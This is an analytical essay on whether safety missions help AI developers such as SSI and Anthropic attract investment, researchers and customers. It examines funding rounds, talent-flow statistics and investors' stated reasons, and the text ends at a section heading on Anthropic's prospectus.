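Anthropic's revenue makes it hard to know why people invest in it. SSI had no revenue, so its investors must have had another reason. They put in $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion. In early 2025, when SSI had roughly 20 employees, it reportedly raised another $2 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion. Fortune (2025) noted during the negotiations that the company had no product ready to sell and that little was known about it beyond its stated aim.

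SSI's total funding is uncertain. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a Chinese report, cites the data company PitchBook for a total of $7 billion by July 2026, but the two rounds above add up to only $3 billion. The chip company Nvidia then announced a further investment. *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) puts it at $5 billion, citing a person briefed on the deal. SSI said it was expanding because its research was now "worth scaling", and that the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

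In August, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that SSI had more than 50 employees and that some investors were believed to be pressing for progress towards a product. One of these investors said a first model would appear within days, but no launch had been reported by early December. SSI is now scaling and seems to face the commercial pressure it hoped to avoid. It has not broken its promise, since it never offered to go slowly.

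#### Sutskever's name or his mission?

Sutskever was one of the most famous scientists in AI before he founded SSI. Fortune (2024) describes his part in AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that many people regard as the start of modern AI. He was also OpenAI's chief scientist when it released ChatGPT. The Wikipedia article *Safe Superintelligence Inc* attributes investors' interest to both his reputation and the company's focus on safety. 卜, in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, attributes the fundraising to his reputation alone.

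One way to separate the two is to look at famous founders with a different mission. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion in the first funding round for Discovery Loop, according to a *Financial Times* report listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Dean's company, which already has 43 staff, aims to speed up science, so a famous scientist can evidently raise a billion dollars without promising safety. In March 2026, Nvidia also made a deal with Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, similar to its deal with SSI. 卜 sees both deals as a way for Nvidia to tie well-known founders to its chips.

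Conjecture, a London company set up in 2022 to work on AI alignment, is the closest example of a company with SSI's mission but a little-known founder. It raised tens of millions of dollars, far less than SSI, and never became a frontier developer. On this evidence, investors backed SSI mainly because of its founder's reputation.

The mission may have added something, but it is hard to say how much because Sutskever was known partly for caring about safety. Geoffrey Hinton, who taught him, publicly contrasted Sutskever's wish to spend significant resources on safety with Altman's interest in profit. The mission may have mattered more to staff than to investors, but it did not keep Gross, who left in June 2025 for Meta just after Meta had tried to buy the company.

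### How one developer led to the next

In 2014, DeepMind was the only one of these companies that existed. By 2024 there were four, and each new one was started by people who distrusted an existing developer. Musk had invested in DeepMind, but by 2016 he was writing that it caused him "extreme mental stress", and he helped start OpenAI largely to stop Google from winning. Anthropic's founders and two of SSI's three founders came from OpenAI. Investors in older companies also backed newer ones, including Tallinn, who went on to lead Anthropic's first funding round.

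Researchers who distrust existing AI developers can reuse Altman's 2015 argument that if AI is coming anyway, it is better for someone trustworthy to build it. People who make this argument usually trust themselves to do so. Starting a new company can therefore make sense to each group of founders, even if all of them would prefer fewer competitors. Each new company also gives the next group of dissatisfied researchers another developer to distrust, so the argument continues to apply.

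But researchers leave successful companies to found rivals in many industries. Eight engineers left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to start Fairchild, and two of them later founded Intel. Dean and Murati also left large AI developers, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. xAI has never had much of a reputation for caution, yet it was worth about $51 billion by early 2025. Some of OpenAI's best people would probably have left to start companies even without a disagreement about safety. The disagreement may have affected how many left together and how soon, which matters because a team that leaves together can begin training large models almost immediately.

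### The problem with studying successes

These developers are well known because they grew, so they are a poor sample for testing whether safety promises cause growth. Suppose 40 AI start-ups promise safety and four become important, while 100 others do not and ten become important. The success rate is 10% in both groups. Someone who studied only the four successful companies that promised safety might conclude that the promise had helped. A fairer test would take all the AI companies founded in a given year and record what each one promised and how famous its founders were before checking which ones grew.

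The cases are also not independent. Musk and Tallinn each backed two of the companies, and Sutskever co-founded two. If this small group was unusually rich or unusually good at finding talent, that alone could explain several of the successes.

The OpenAI emails partly avoid the problem, because the people who wrote them did not know how OpenAI would turn out. In 2015 OpenAI's founders expected a public-spirited mission to attract researchers they could not otherwise afford, and they recruited some of them. The emails don't show how many came for safety and how many came for open research or to work with Sutskever and his colleagues.

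## Do researchers move to the developer they think safer?

Engineers leave Anthropic's main rivals to join it far more often than they go the other way. The best-known figures come from SignalFire, an American venture capital firm that keeps a large database of people's careers. SignalFire (2025) found that for every engineer who left Anthropic for OpenAI, eight moved in the opposite direction. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one.

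SignalFire also reported that 80% of the staff Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier stayed through their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Two months later, the firm reported that 88% of people who receive a technical job offer from Anthropic accept it.

This evidence fits the idea that researchers prefer a developer they think is safer, but it also fits several other explanations. Some of the numbers are weaker evidence than they seem.

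### How SignalFire got its numbers

SignalFire took its retention figures from public LinkedIn profiles, so someone who changes jobs without updating their profile appears to have stayed. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) names two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta and had not updated their public profiles. Meta's AI staff also have no separate company page on LinkedIn, so the 64% figure covers Meta as a whole and is a poor guide to how long its AI researchers stay.

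Anthropic's 80% is based on a group of probably around 100 people. Jackson describes them as people hired between 2021 and early 2023, and Anthropic had only 85 staff at the start of 2023, according to The Information, a technology news site. In a group that size, Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is only about two people. Its lead over OpenAI is too large to be explained by chance, but OpenAI's board removed and then reinstated its chief executive during those two years, which may have unsettled staff whatever they thought about safety.

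SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) puts Anthropic's offer acceptance rate at 88%. SignalFire wrote the article with Nick Lewis, who runs recruitment for Anthropic's sales and marketing teams. The article doesn't explain how the rate was calculated, and it gives no rate for any other AI developer. The figure can't come from LinkedIn, because people don't list the offers they refuse. Lewis says that every candidate has an interview about culture and that Anthropic turns away very able people who don't care about its mission. A company that makes offers mainly to people who already like it will have a high acceptance rate.

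The same article gives an acceptance rate of 95% for sales and marketing jobs. If people accepted offers mainly because they worried about AI, one might expect the rate to be higher among researchers, who know more about the risks, than among salespeople. Researchers also tend to have better alternatives, so the comparison is only suggestive.

SignalFire has no obvious stake in Anthropic. It says it invests in young companies, up to their second large funding round, and has about 120 in its portfolio. Anthropic is not on its *AI/ML Tools* list, but that list covers only part of the portfolio, so SignalFire could still have a small holding. The firm does have another interest in striking results, because it offers the same database to its companies as a recruiting tool.

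### How much of the flow is just growth?

A flow ratio can be high even if nobody prefers the company that gains. Suppose a large developer has 4,000 researchers, a small one has 500, and 10% of the staff at each leave every year. The large developer only replaces its leavers, so it has 400 vacancies, while the small one also doubles in size, so it has 550. If the whole industry has 10,000 vacancies and leavers fill them regardless of employer, about 22 researchers a year would move from the large developer to the small one and about 2 would move the other way, a ratio of 11 to 1.

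The small developer has 5.5% of the vacancies, so it gets 22 of the 400 people leaving the large one. The large developer has 4% of the vacancies, so it gets 2 of the 50 people leaving the small one. Eleven people therefore move from the large developer to the small one for each person who moves the other way. This is about the ratio SignalFire found for DeepMind, although nobody in the example has any preference between developers.

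Growth accounts for the whole of that ratio. If the small developer had also only replaced its leavers, it would have had 50 vacancies and attracted 2 people from the large one, for a ratio of 1 to 1. More generally, if companies A and B grow at yearly rates g_A and g_B, and a fraction q of the staff at each leave every year, the ratio of moves from A to B to moves from B to A is

(g_B + q) / (g_A + q).

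Size drops out because a larger company has more people leaving but also more vacancies to fill.

Real growth rates show how much of SignalFire's result this explains. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the number of these staff has grown since 2022 by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If 10% of staff leave each year, the formula gives the results below.

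| Route | SignalFire's flow ratio | Ratio from growth alone | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Anthropic | 8 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 5.3 times |
| DeepMind to Anthropic | 11 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 | 2.5 times |

DeepMind has the higher ratio, but growth explains much more of it, so the flow from OpenAI is the stronger sign that people preferred Anthropic. The numbers depend on the period. In 2023, according to The Information, Anthropic grew from 85 staff to 300 while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. Growth alone would then have produced a ratio of about 2.3 to 1, leaving a factor of 3.5 that growth would not explain.

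This calculation assumes that SignalFire counted the people who moved. "8 times more likely" could instead compare each engineer's chance of moving, and it is unclear from SignalFire's notes on method which is meant. If SignalFire compared chances, growth would explain none of the OpenAI ratio. OpenAI was filling more jobs than Anthropic in 2023, so an Anthropic engineer with no preference between the two would have been more likely to move to OpenAI than an OpenAI engineer to Anthropic.

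Employers also try to stop people leaving. DeepMind reportedly makes some researchers wait six to twelve months, on full pay, before they can join a rival (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). These waits reduce the number of people going from DeepMind to Anthropic, so researchers' preference for Anthropic may be stronger than that number suggests. They also help explain why DeepMind keeps its staff almost as well as Anthropic does.

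Growth therefore does not explain everything, and engineers probably preferred Anthropic to both rivals in 2023 and 2024. SignalFire's data cannot show why. A breakdown by type of job would help, because a preference based on safety should be strongest among people who work on safety.

### Figures from 2026

SignalFire (2026) found that the workforces of frontier developers increasingly resemble those of the big technology companies, with large sales, finance and recruitment departments. It did not update the previous year's flow ratios.

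In Zeki's newer data, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic was only slightly ahead of Meta, which has never had much of a reputation for caution.

Zeki also compared how many people each company hired with how many it lost. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Growth inflates these ratios too, but combining them with growth rates gives a rough estimate of annual departures. Anthropic, growing by 152% a year, would lose staff equal to about 7% of its starting workforce. OpenAI, growing by 97%, would lose about 21%. The estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but the gap is wide.

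Part of the gap may be because Anthropic's staff have had little time to leave. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that, in November 2026, half of them had been there for less than about nine months. Few people leave any job that soon, and fewer still when the company is about to go public.

### What people said when they moved

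Jan Leike gave the clearest safety reason of anyone who has moved between these companies. He co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had also failed to give his team the resources it had promised. He joined Anthropic the same month. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes his new job as almost identical to his old one, so a change of role cannot explain the move.

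John Schulman also moved from OpenAI, which he co-founded, to Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, but that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. His move is therefore weaker evidence that researchers leave employers they consider careless. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months and then joined Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab.

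Anthropic's best-known recruits of 2026 mostly talked about things other than safety. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since led Tesla's work on self-driving, joined in May. He said that the next few years at the frontier of language models would be "especially formative" and that he wanted to get back to research (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). His job is to build a team for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. This is capabilities work, so if Anthropic's safety reputation helped attract him, it sped up development, as critics fear.

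Several of the other arrivals build data centres and computing systems. Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of xAI, said he had come to "focus on compute" and that he and Anthropic's team had a similar vision. Eric Boyd, who had run Microsoft's AI platform, praised the combination of leading models and a culture committed to its mission. He mentioned the models first, but the order of words in a LinkedIn post is weak evidence of his priorities. According to Udinmwen (2026, *Google's head of data center design has jumped ship to Anthropic*), Anthropic also hired Google's head of data centre design in October.

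John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. He had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold team to other work over the previous year, and 13 of the 29 people who wrote the main AlphaFold2 paper have now left, according to Nolan's 2026 article. Two of them, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, joined Anthropic shortly after Jumper. They may have wanted to keep working with him, or to find somewhere that would let them carry on with science.

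Noam Shazeer left Google within a day of Jumper and went to OpenAI. He had helped lead Gemini, Google's main family of models, and could surely have had a job at Anthropic if he had wanted one. Jeff Dean and three colleagues left Google two months later and started their own company. The senior people who left Google that summer therefore did not all go to the developer with the strongest reputation for safety.

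Press reports as a whole show a similar pattern. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows*, an automated compilation of news coverage, lists 51 moves by researchers between January 2025 and August 2026. Fourteen were from OpenAI to Meta, the most common route, and six were from DeepMind to Anthropic. The list probably exaggerates Meta's share, because journalists write mainly about famous people and Meta's hiring spree was widely covered.

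Of the people named here, those who gave safety or alignment as their reason worked on safety or alignment, while those who build models and data centres usually gave other reasons or none. If that held more widely, a safety reputation would mostly attract people who do safety work, and would speed up AI less than one would guess from the total number of recruits. But half a dozen public statements are far too few to show this. Engineers who care about safety also may not mention it, particularly if it would insult former colleagues.

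People may also give safety as a reason because someone has asked them to. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. New employees have good reason to comply with the chief executive's request, so rivals hear about safety more often than they would if recruits volunteered their reasons, and they may hear less about the shares.

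### Shares, models and freedom

At the price of Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore. Fore cites an estimate that 598 employees other than the founders, out of a workforce of about 5,300, had become worth over $100 million each. People who had joined in the last few months presumably had far less.

Nobody who joined Anthropic in 2022 could have counted on this. By 2025 a candidate could reasonably hope for a large gain, and by 2026 money alone was enough reason to join. The case for safety as a motive is therefore strongest for the earliest recruits. It is also stronger for SignalFire's ratios, which seem to describe moves in 2023 and 2024, than for Zeki's, which extend into the months before the share sale.

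The hope of getting rich from shares is a good explanation for leaving DeepMind for Anthropic, but a weaker one for leaving OpenAI. Google, which owns DeepMind, and Meta were already public companies, so their staff could not expect the gains that a start-up can offer. OpenAI's staff could, because their company was also private and growing quickly. Safety therefore remains a serious possible explanation for moves from OpenAI to Anthropic.

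Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan in 2026 why people were leaving. They mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety was not among the reasons she reports. Five people are too few to represent the whole company, but their account is relevant because Anthropic was supposedly recruiting most easily from DeepMind.

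Researchers also care about their freedom to choose and publish their own work. In 2025 DeepMind began delaying some papers on generative AI by six months, according to the *Financial Times*, and it was moving staff from open-ended science to Gemini. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products for Google. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success partly to flexible working, little emphasis on job titles and the independence it gives researchers.

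The same firm suggests that engineers want to work on products they admire, and Claude had become a favourite among programmers. This probably mattered more from 2024 onwards. In 2023, OpenAI's models were better known and generally stronger, and an engineer who left for Anthropic was usually moving to a company with a less certain future. Friendship is a better explanation for those early moves, because Anthropic's founders had all recently worked with OpenAI's staff, and people often follow colleagues they trust. Some of those friendships had formed around a shared worry about AI, though, so it may be impossible to separate the two motives completely.

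### Would Anthropic's staff leave for Meta's money?

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading researchers for a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself. Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The offers were something like an experiment, because a company with little reputation for safety was suddenly offering far more than the market rate.

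Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He thought it unfair to pay someone ten times more than an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick their name. According to Jackson, he said that several of his staff had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He believed that Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, and that money could not buy it. At least two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, reportedly left for Meta.

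If people turned down tens of millions of dollars because they thought Anthropic safer, the size of the compensating differential for safety depends on what they expected their shares to become worth. An engineer who held $5 million of Anthropic shares in the middle of 2025 and refused $50 million from Meta gave up nothing if she expected the shares to rise tenfold. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, and Fore puts its value after the November 2026 share sale at $1.35 trillion, so a tenfold rise would have been an underestimate.

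Staff at other companies also refused Meta. Altman, who was no more neutral than Amodei, admitted that a few great people had left but said that none of OpenAI's best had accepted. Still, OpenAI appears to have lost more people to Meta than Anthropic did, even allowing for OpenAI's larger size. Without knowing how many offers Meta made to each company's staff, we cannot tell whether Anthropic's people were harder to tempt or received fewer offers.

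Andrew Tulloch was one of those who refused. He had stayed at Facebook in 2016 because OpenAI's pay was too low, and by 2025 he had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he turned down a package from Meta that might have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description, and he joined the company a few months later. Thinking Machines did not recruit mainly on safety, so loyalty to a start-up and belief in its prospects can evidently be enough for someone to refuse a huge sum, at least for a while.

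Researchers may also have had reasons to avoid Meta in particular. Jackson mentions its disappointing models, copyright lawsuits and repeated privacy violations. Only three of the 14 researchers who wrote the 2023 paper on Llama, Meta's best-known family of models, still worked there. A fairer test of how much researchers value safety would be an equally large offer from a company with excellent models and a reputation for carelessness about safety.

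### What researchers say they want

Many AI researchers are concerned about safety, and a careful developer might attract them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from autumn 2023 of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 70% of them thought AI safety research should have a higher priority than it did. But they were giving an opinion about the field, and were not asked whether they would accept a lower salary to work for a safer developer.

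The VC Corner's *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate, an OpenAI Co-Founder* reports that Heather Doshay, a partner at SignalFire, asks job candidates to name their dream company, and that they name Anthropic most often. The VC Corner takes this as a sign that mission still matters to people at the top of the field. However, the sample includes only candidates Doshay meets, and they may name Anthropic for reasons other than safety, such as interesting work, prestige or the chance to get rich.

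In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung, Kahn and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that these researchers had moderate trust in most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, but little trust in Facebook, now called Meta. Six years later, Meta hired some of the most sought-after researchers in the world. Those it hired may not have been among those surveyed, and a researcher may distrust a company but expect to do good work there. Even so, widespread distrust did not prevent Meta from becoming the second most common destination for people leaving DeepMind.

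## Who has funded Anthropic, and did safety matter to them?

Investors who worried about AI risk provided much of Anthropic's funding in its first two years. Since 2023, nearly all of the company's funding has come from cloud companies, chip makers, investment funds and, in November 2026, the stock market.

Start-ups raise money in rounds labelled with letters, beginning with Series A. The table shows each round's post-money valuation, which is the company's value at the price investors paid, including the new money. A run rate is the current pace of sales extended over a full year.

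| Date and round | Amount | Post-money valuation | Main investors | Revenue at the time | Stated or apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, Series A | $124 million | Not published | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt | None | Support for Anthropic's research mission |
| 2022, Series B | $580 million | Not published | Sam Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research | None | Research on the safety of large models |
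| Early 2023, Google | $300 million | About $3 billion | Google | Little or none | Apparently cloud business |
| May 2023, Series C | $450 million | $4.1 billion to almost $5 billion | Spark Capital, Google, Salesforce Ventures, Zoom Ventures | Just beginning | The team, its products and its mission |
| 2023–2024, Amazon | About $8 billion | Not published | Amazon | $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 | Apparently cloud business |
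| March 2025, Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | About $1 billion a year | Apparently growth |
| September 2025, Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | GIC and others | Between $1 billion and $10 billion a year | Apparently growth |
| February 2026, Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | $14 billion run rate | Coding and business products; GIC also mentioned safety |
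| May 2026, Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | $47 billion run rate | Large-scale adoption of Claude |
| November 2026, public offering | $81 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Stock-market investors | $33.2 billion in nine months | Many buyers, with no common statement |
| November 2026, private sale | $26 billion | Same price per share | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies | As above | Apparently chip and cloud business |

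Most of the amounts come from Anthropic's own announcements. The valuations for 2023 are less certain. Analytics Drift reported that Google received a 10% stake for its $300 million, which implies a valuation of about $3 billion, and Businessworld collected the two estimates for Series C. Amazon's total and the yearly revenue figures up to 2025 come from *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026). The table leaves out Series D and several smaller deals.

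The $81 billion is the size of the public offering before the banks used their right to buy extra shares, which had raised it to $93.5 billion when the sale closed (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, because its founders were selling some of the shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation comes from *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) and includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, which probably explains why Fore's estimate was lower, at $1.35 trillion.

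### The investors who worried about AI

Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed DeepMind, led Anthropic's Series A round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives large sums to AI safety research, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation concerned with the dangers of new technology. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the best-known investor with no particular reputation for worrying about AI.

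In its announcement, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and promised to make large models more reliable and easier to understand. Dario Amodei said the goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and the company listed GPT-3 and research on scaling among the team's earlier achievements. Anthropic did not promise to avoid capabilities work, and anyone who invested because they feared AI could see that their money would pay for large models. Presumably they agreed with Anthropic that safety researchers needed to study such models.

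Series B was nearly five times larger. Anthropic had only about 40 staff, so the round came to about $14.5 million per employee, far more than the company needed for salaries. Anthropic said it would build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study the safety of models that need a lot of computing power.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and he and his companies provided about $500 million of it. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. But his companies also made many ordinary investments, and he may have expected a profit from this one too. If profit was his main reason, investors motivated by AI risk provided only around $200 million of the $704 million Anthropic raised in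 its first two rounds.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023 of defrauding FTX's customers, so some of the money he invested in Anthropic may not have been his. FTX's administrators later sold its Anthropic shares to repay creditors. Anthropic had received the investment in 2022, so the sale didn't affect how much it could spend.

### How commercial investors took over

Anthropic lost its largest backer when FTX collapsed in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and ordinary investors began to discover how popular a chatbot could be. Google invested in Anthropic within a few months.

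The turning point was Anthropic's Series C funding round in May 2023, when none of the investors it named was known mainly for worrying about AI. Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, led the round, and the investment arms of two software companies, Salesforce and Zoom, took part. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark who specialises in growing software companies, joined Anthropic's board. She praised its "mission to build reliable and honest AI systems", but also its technical team and the public's enthusiasm for its products. Anthropic planned to spend the money on products and business customers as well as safety research.

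FTX failed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, so it is hard to tell whether investors worried about AI would otherwise have kept leading Anthropic's rounds. They could perhaps have provided another $450 million, but few donors of any kind could have matched Amazon's $8 billion.

The reasons investors gave in 2026 were mostly commercial. When Anthropic (2026) announced Series G, Philippe Laffont of the investment firm Coatue praised the company's focus on coding and business customers, and its ability to grow quickly. Verdict reported that Brad Gerstner of Altimeter, one of the firms that led Series H, pointed to Claude's large-scale adoption. Choo Yong Cheen of GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, was the exception. He said Anthropic was setting "a new standard for safety, performance, and scale".

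These remarks are weak evidence of what investors privately thought, since they appeared in announcements meant to flatter the company. Anthropic's descriptions of how it would spend the money are not much better evidence. In February, it said it would spend Series G on frontier research, products and infrastructure, in a sentence that did not mention safety. In May, after loosening its pledge to pause, Anthropic (2026) listed safety and interpretability research first among the uses of Series H. Investors' motives are unlikely to have changed that much in three months.

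The motives of the cloud and chip companies are easier to guess, because they sell Anthropic computing power and their investments help a large customer grow. Series H included $15 billion that big cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to Quartz (2026). In November, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip maker TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares in the private sale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that Anthropic had by then promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

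The shares in the private sale carry no votes, so these companies cannot use them to influence how careful Anthropic is. Nvidia also invested in Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which suggests that it will back a promising customer whether or not that customer has a safety mission.

### Half a per cent of the money

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and went through the prospectus in detail, puts the total that Anthropic raised before its public offering at $141 billion. The share from Series A and Series B is

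($124 million + $580 million) ÷ $141 billion = 0.5%.

PitchBook (2026), which collects data on investments, had counted $126.8 billion by June, which makes the share 0.6%. The November sales brought Anthropic about $118 billion more, and the share fell below 0.3%.

At first, Series A and Series B made up all the money Anthropic had raised. By May 2023, after Google's investment and Series C, their share had fallen to roughly half. After Amazon had invested its $8 billion, their share was less than 8%.

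A sum this small can still matter a great deal, because the later rounds in the table would not have happened if Anthropic had run out of money in 2022. Series A and Series B paid for the staff, experiments and computing power that gave Anthropic something to show Google and Spark. Claude began to earn revenue in 2023, and growth in that revenue attracted much larger investors.

$704 million was also a lot of money for an AI laboratory at the time. It was about five times what OpenAI's non-profit ever received in donations, and 70% of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019.

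Anthropic has also spent little of the money it raised later. Mowshowitz reports that it still had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. By then it had spent only about $10 billion more than it had earned, and the $704 million is about 7% of that. The unspent money is still useful because suppliers will sign long contracts with a customer that can clearly pay.

If nobody else would have funded the same founders in 2021, all $141 billion depended on the early investors Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. If another backer would have, the two men changed little except who owned shares in the company.

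### Did later investors pay extra for a careful company?

A simple way to check whether investors paid more because they approved of Anthropic is to divide its valuation by its annual revenue.

Investors valued Anthropic at about 60 times its revenue in March 2025, 27 times in February 2026 and 21 times in May 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, so by the end of that year the March valuation was only about six times revenue. An investor who foresaw even part of this growth didn't need an ethical reason to pay the March price.

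Demand for the November offering supports the same conclusion. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* that by the Sunday before the sale, investors had ordered close to seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering. Fund managers often ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only part of an order, so the real demand was probably lower. But Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at $83 rather than the $70 to $78 it had suggested. With that many ordinary buyers, the few who would have paid extra for safety can hardly have affected the price.

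Nobody can apply this test to Series A or Series B, because Anthropic had no revenue and did not publish a valuation. Dubach argues that investors did pay a premium for safety between 2021 and 2023, when they backed a laboratory that was supposed to raise its rivals' safety standards. He expects the premium to shrink now that Anthropic is a frontier company whose safety commitments restrict what it can sell. Such a premium is plausible for someone like Tallinn, but Dubach does not compare the price of Anthropic's early shares with that of a similar start-up that made no safety promises, so the premium remains a guess.

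### Can safety raise money through customers?

Safety can also raise money indirectly. For example, a bank might buy Claude because it trusts Anthropic, and investors might then put in more money because Anthropic's revenue has grown.

Even a modest customer preference for safety could bring in far more investment than Series A and Series B did. Suppose a tenth of Anthropic's $47 billion revenue run rate in May 2026 came from businesses that had chosen Claude for safety. Without them, the run rate would have been $4.7 billion lower. If investors had still paid 21 times revenue for the same fraction of the company, Series H would have raised $58.5 billion instead of $65 billion. The $6.5 billion difference is about nine times what Series A and Series B raised together. If those businesses would otherwise have bought from OpenAI, though, much of that investment might have gone to OpenAI instead.

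Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and making models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". PitchBook reports that business customers account for 80% of Anthropic's business. In February 2026 Anthropic had more than 500 customers spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier, and by June it had more than 1,000.

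Surveys give some support to the idea that buyers want trustworthy models. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey from the first half of 2026 of 820 people who make decisions about AI for their organisations. Respondents most often named reliability, including models that make things up, as a top difficulty (55%), followed by privacy and security (53%). Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* lists trust and cost among the things that matter to business customers.

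However, the survey covered AI products in general, and it did not show that buyers consider Anthropic more trustworthy than its rivals. Businesses also mean something much narrower by safety than Tallinn does. A company that uses AI to handle insurance claims wants a model that gets the claims right and does not leak customers' records. The company need not have a view on whether AI could escape human control.

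The two kinds of safety overlap in the research. When Anthropic raised its Series C, it said its alignment techniques helped models follow precise instructions and cope with people who try to trick them. A customer would welcome both improvements without thinking of them as safety. In that case, Anthropic's safety research helps sell Claude by making it a better product, and the company's reputation for caution may add nothing.

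Anthropic's sales also have explanations unrelated to safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on business customers. In early 2026, Claude was also the only frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud services, so companies could easily buy it through a supplier they already used. Claude Code, a tool that writes software, went on general sale in May 2025, and by February 2026 its run rate exceeded $2.5 billion, 18% of the company's total. Programmers can judge such a tool within a day by whether its code works. Dubach believes that Anthropic won its contracts with companies in regulated industries, such as the drug maker Pfizer, through direct comparisons with competing products.

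The summer of 2026 offers a rough test of whether customers chose Anthropic for safety. Its revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz blames the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions worries about how Anthropic stores customers' data, and claims that business is always slower at that time of year. If customers had been buying mainly for safety, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. But 45% in three months is very fast, and some customers may have stayed because they trusted Anthropic.

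Surveying businesses about why they chose Claude over a particular competitor would provide much better evidence. Sales records could also help if they showed Anthropic winning more contracts than OpenAI with hospitals and banks when the two companies' models were equally good and cost the same.

### Safety in the prospectus

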